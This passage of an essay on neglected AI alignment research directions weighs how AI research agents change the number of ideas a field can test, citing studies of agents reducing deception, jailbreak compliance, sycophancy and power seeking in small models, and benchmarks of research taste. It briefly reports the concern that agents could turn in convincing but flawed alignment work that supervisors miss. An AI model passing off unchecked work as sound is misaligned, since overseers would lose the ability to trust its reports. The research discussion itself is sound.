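The clearest sign that a direction has been overlooked is that an expert wants it pursued and says why nobody is doing it. Anthropic's alignment science team published a list of research directions it considered important, many of which it lacked the capacity to take on. One, unexplored as far as the team knew, was to detect automatically when a strong model understands something about an input that a weaker model doesn't. Another, which the team called important but underexplored, was whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer (chain-of-thought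 faithfulness). Arb's review for the same year lists 17 pieces of work on monitoring such reasoning, so researchers were already filling at least one related gap.

A funder could directly measure the difference in success rates between neglected and popular directions by picking some of each at random and funding a fair test of each one. The number of tests needed depends on how large a difference the funder wants to detect. Suppose 10% of popular directions succeed and 5% of neglected ones do. The funder would need about 430 tests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. At two researcher-years per test, that is about 1,700 researcher-years, or half of all the work the field has ever done, going by McAleese's head count. If the rates were 30% and 5%, about 35 tests of each kind would be enough, which is 140 researcher-years.

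## AI systems as researchers

The funder's experiment would cost so much because a fair test takes about two years of a person's work. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, now do some of that work. As they do more of it, the number of people in a field becomes a worse measure of how many ideas the field can test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how much agents do for the company's researchers. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

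These tasks are small pieces of a project, since two researcher-years contain over a thousand of them. If they were typical of a researcher's work, and nobody had to check what the agents did, researchers would be left with 54% of their old work and could finish almost twice as many tests. The real gain may be smaller, because researchers presumably hand over the tasks that suit agents best, and it takes time to notice when an agent has failed. It may also be larger, because agents can run experiments that nobody would have had time for.

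If agents eventually cut the human time for a fair test from two years to ten weeks, 3,600 researcher-years would cover about 18,000 tests instead of 1,800. In a space of 10,000 directions, random testing on that scale would leave 17% untouched instead of 84%, with no change in the number of researchers.

The number of tests would then depend more on money. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. If all 604 technical researchers on McAleese's list used as much as OpenAI's median researcher, they would need about $330 million a year, which is over two fifths of the total value of the individual grants listed in *A genealogy of AI safety*. A researcher at a large company may soon be able to test far more ideas than one on a small grant, even though each adds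 one to the head count.

Agents may also make the idea space grow faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR interprets an investigation of Anthropic by METR colleagues as showing that AI has already made the company's progress at least twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. If so, new models would open new directions and make findings about old models outdated sooner.

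### Searching with a clear score

The most direct test of agents as alignment researchers comes from Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

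Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could read each other's results and reuse each other's code.

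For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety took up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the scores without damaging the model's other abilities.

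The agents had far more attempts, though. For each failure, there were about four human ideas, which the researchers couldn't revise after seeing results, and roughly 150 scored AI methods. If AI methods were no better than human ones, so that each of the 154 was equally likely to come first, an AI method would still win 97% of the time, and AI would win on all seven failures about 83% of the time. The comparison is therefore good evidence for running many tests but weak evidence that the agents had better ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either.

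Running that many tests was cheap. A full 48-hour search by five agents cost at most $960, at about $4 an hour per agent, excluding GPU costs. The human researchers received $150 an hour, so one of them would have earned $1,200 in eight hours.

Better methods for addressing these failures evidently existed, and people could have found them with tools they already had. This supports the claim that good ideas remain untried, but most of the methods were variations on familiar directions. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself, which builds on a published approach. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents produced 1,601 methods in all, nearly as many as the 1,800 tests allotted to the whole field in the coverage model, but they tried far fewer distinct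 directions.

In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues let the agents test only methods that an AI judge considered sufficiently new. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the new method for sycophancy did worse. Two runs are too few to show how often novelty helps, but in at least one case the agents had missed a better method by staying with the dominant literature.

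Thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea showed no measurable difference in performance from thirty in which the agents chose their own starting point. But the agents could drop the researcher's idea after giving it a fair try, and both groups had read the same literature. The study's designers had also already made the most important choice of direction when they decided which failures to work on and how to measure them.

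Chen and colleagues' agents left a description of every method they tried, including failures, which people seldom publish. Such a record would be useful even where agents have no good ideas.

Much of alignment has no benchmark to optimise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks whose results people can't easily check. Agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. A field might then record thousands of tests without having tested the ideas fairly, and the flawed tests would be equally misleading whether they supported an idea or made it look hopeless.

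### Choosing experiments and choosing directions

Agents also do well at choosing experiments when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. Each model or expert chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same AI system wrote the code for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours on one GPU.

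The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months.

They achieved this mainly by adapting and combining known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model check 540 of the models' final submissions against the literature, and it found no genuinely new component in any of them. It found none in the experts' submissions either, so the problems may not have needed one.

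A clear score seems to help here too. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, and its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had known how their work would be scored, so the second comparison is biased against the model, and four problems are too few for a firm conclusion.

A researcher deciding whether to pursue a neglected idea has no score to go by yet, and getting one could take a year. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer to this situation in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten safety researchers to rate them. Four researchers rated each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other, and a model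 has to predict which.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would be right 77% of the time. Almost all the other models scored close enough to 50% to have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agent tasks. The margin of error for a single model is about ten percentage points, so the ranking means little. Even so, there is no sign of the rapid improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn found.

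Fable 5 did better when the two proposals answered different questions, getting 69% of those 74 pairs right. Judging by its overall score, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its question, even though they had been told not to.

In *TasteVal*, a model that chooses a bad experiment sees the result and can try something else. In *TASTE*, it sees two plans once, and its choice is scored against researchers' preferences because nobody has carried out the proposals. A model could therefore lose points for being right when the researchers were wrong. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough basis for their judgments, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model used little reasoning and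 apparently no web search.

The researchers' own disagreements bear on the question of how much neglect counts against an idea. Before any discussion, two researchers comparing the same proposals agreed only 53% of the time, hardly more than if they had tossed coins. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability $q$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

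$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.53,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q\approx 0.62$$

If safety researchers' first impressions are right only 62% of the time, a quick rejection by one of them is weak evidence that an idea is poor. Agreement rose to 68% when a researcher was strongly confident after discussion, so a researcher's confidence is worth asking about. However, all the proposals came from one model and may have been closer in quality than the ideas people usually choose between.

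In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) similarly found that the newest models' proposals had better study designs than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly not better questions.

### More tests or more of the same

If agents all favour the same ideas, running more tests won't necessarily cover many more ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto reported an early sign of this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They had a language model generate 4,000 short research ideas on a topic, and only about 200 were left after they removed the duplicates.

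Reviewers in that study rated the AI ideas as more novel than those of human experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) then tested ideas in practice by having 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned one, written by either an expert or a model. But when reviewers saw the results, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but their ideas still lack variety. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Ziyu Chen and two colleagues, 2026) found that strong models produce reasonable ideas from a narrower range than people do. Using several models may not help much if they have all learned similar preferences from similar text.

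Researchers who use AI may also crowd into the same topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. AI-assisted work was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. "AI" here includes older machine learning methods as well as language models. The scientists who adopted it might have been more productive even without it.

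The coverage model shows how these two effects could offset each other. In the earlier example of a crowded field, 80% of 1,800 tests went to the 100 most popular of 1,000 directions, and about 603 directions were left untouched. Here is what happens if agents multiply the number of tests by ten:

| Tests | Share going to the 100 favourites | Directions left untouched |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,800 | 80% | 603 |
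| 18,000 | 80% | 16 |
| 18,000 | 95% | 331 |
| 18,000 | 98% | 603 |
| 18,000 | 99% | 737 |

If the number of tests rises tenfold, crowding has to rise from 80% to 98% to cancel the increase, because 20% of 1,800 and 2% of 18,000 are both 360. By this measure, a 4.6% narrowing of topics would matter little beside a threefold rise in output. Crowding as strong as that among the agents working on sycophancy could cancel a tenfold rise, although their 98% figure describes the methods they chose for a single problem, not which problems they chose.

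Agents are also easier to redirect than people. A funder can't order 600 researchers to stop working on fashionable topics, but Chen and colleagues got less conventional methods from agents just by adding a judge that rejected familiar ones. If agents crowd into the same research directions, it may be partly because nobody has instructed them to explore different ones.

To find out which effect is larger, a funder could randomly choose half of a group of teams and give them a generous budget for agents. After a year or two, someone who didn't know which teams had the budget would count how many previously untested directions each team had tested fairly. If the teams with agents had tested more, the extra tests would have outweighed any extra crowding, even if a larger share of their work had gone to popular topics. The person counting would need to set the boundaries between directions beforehand,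 so that many variations on one direction wouldn't be counted as separate directions.
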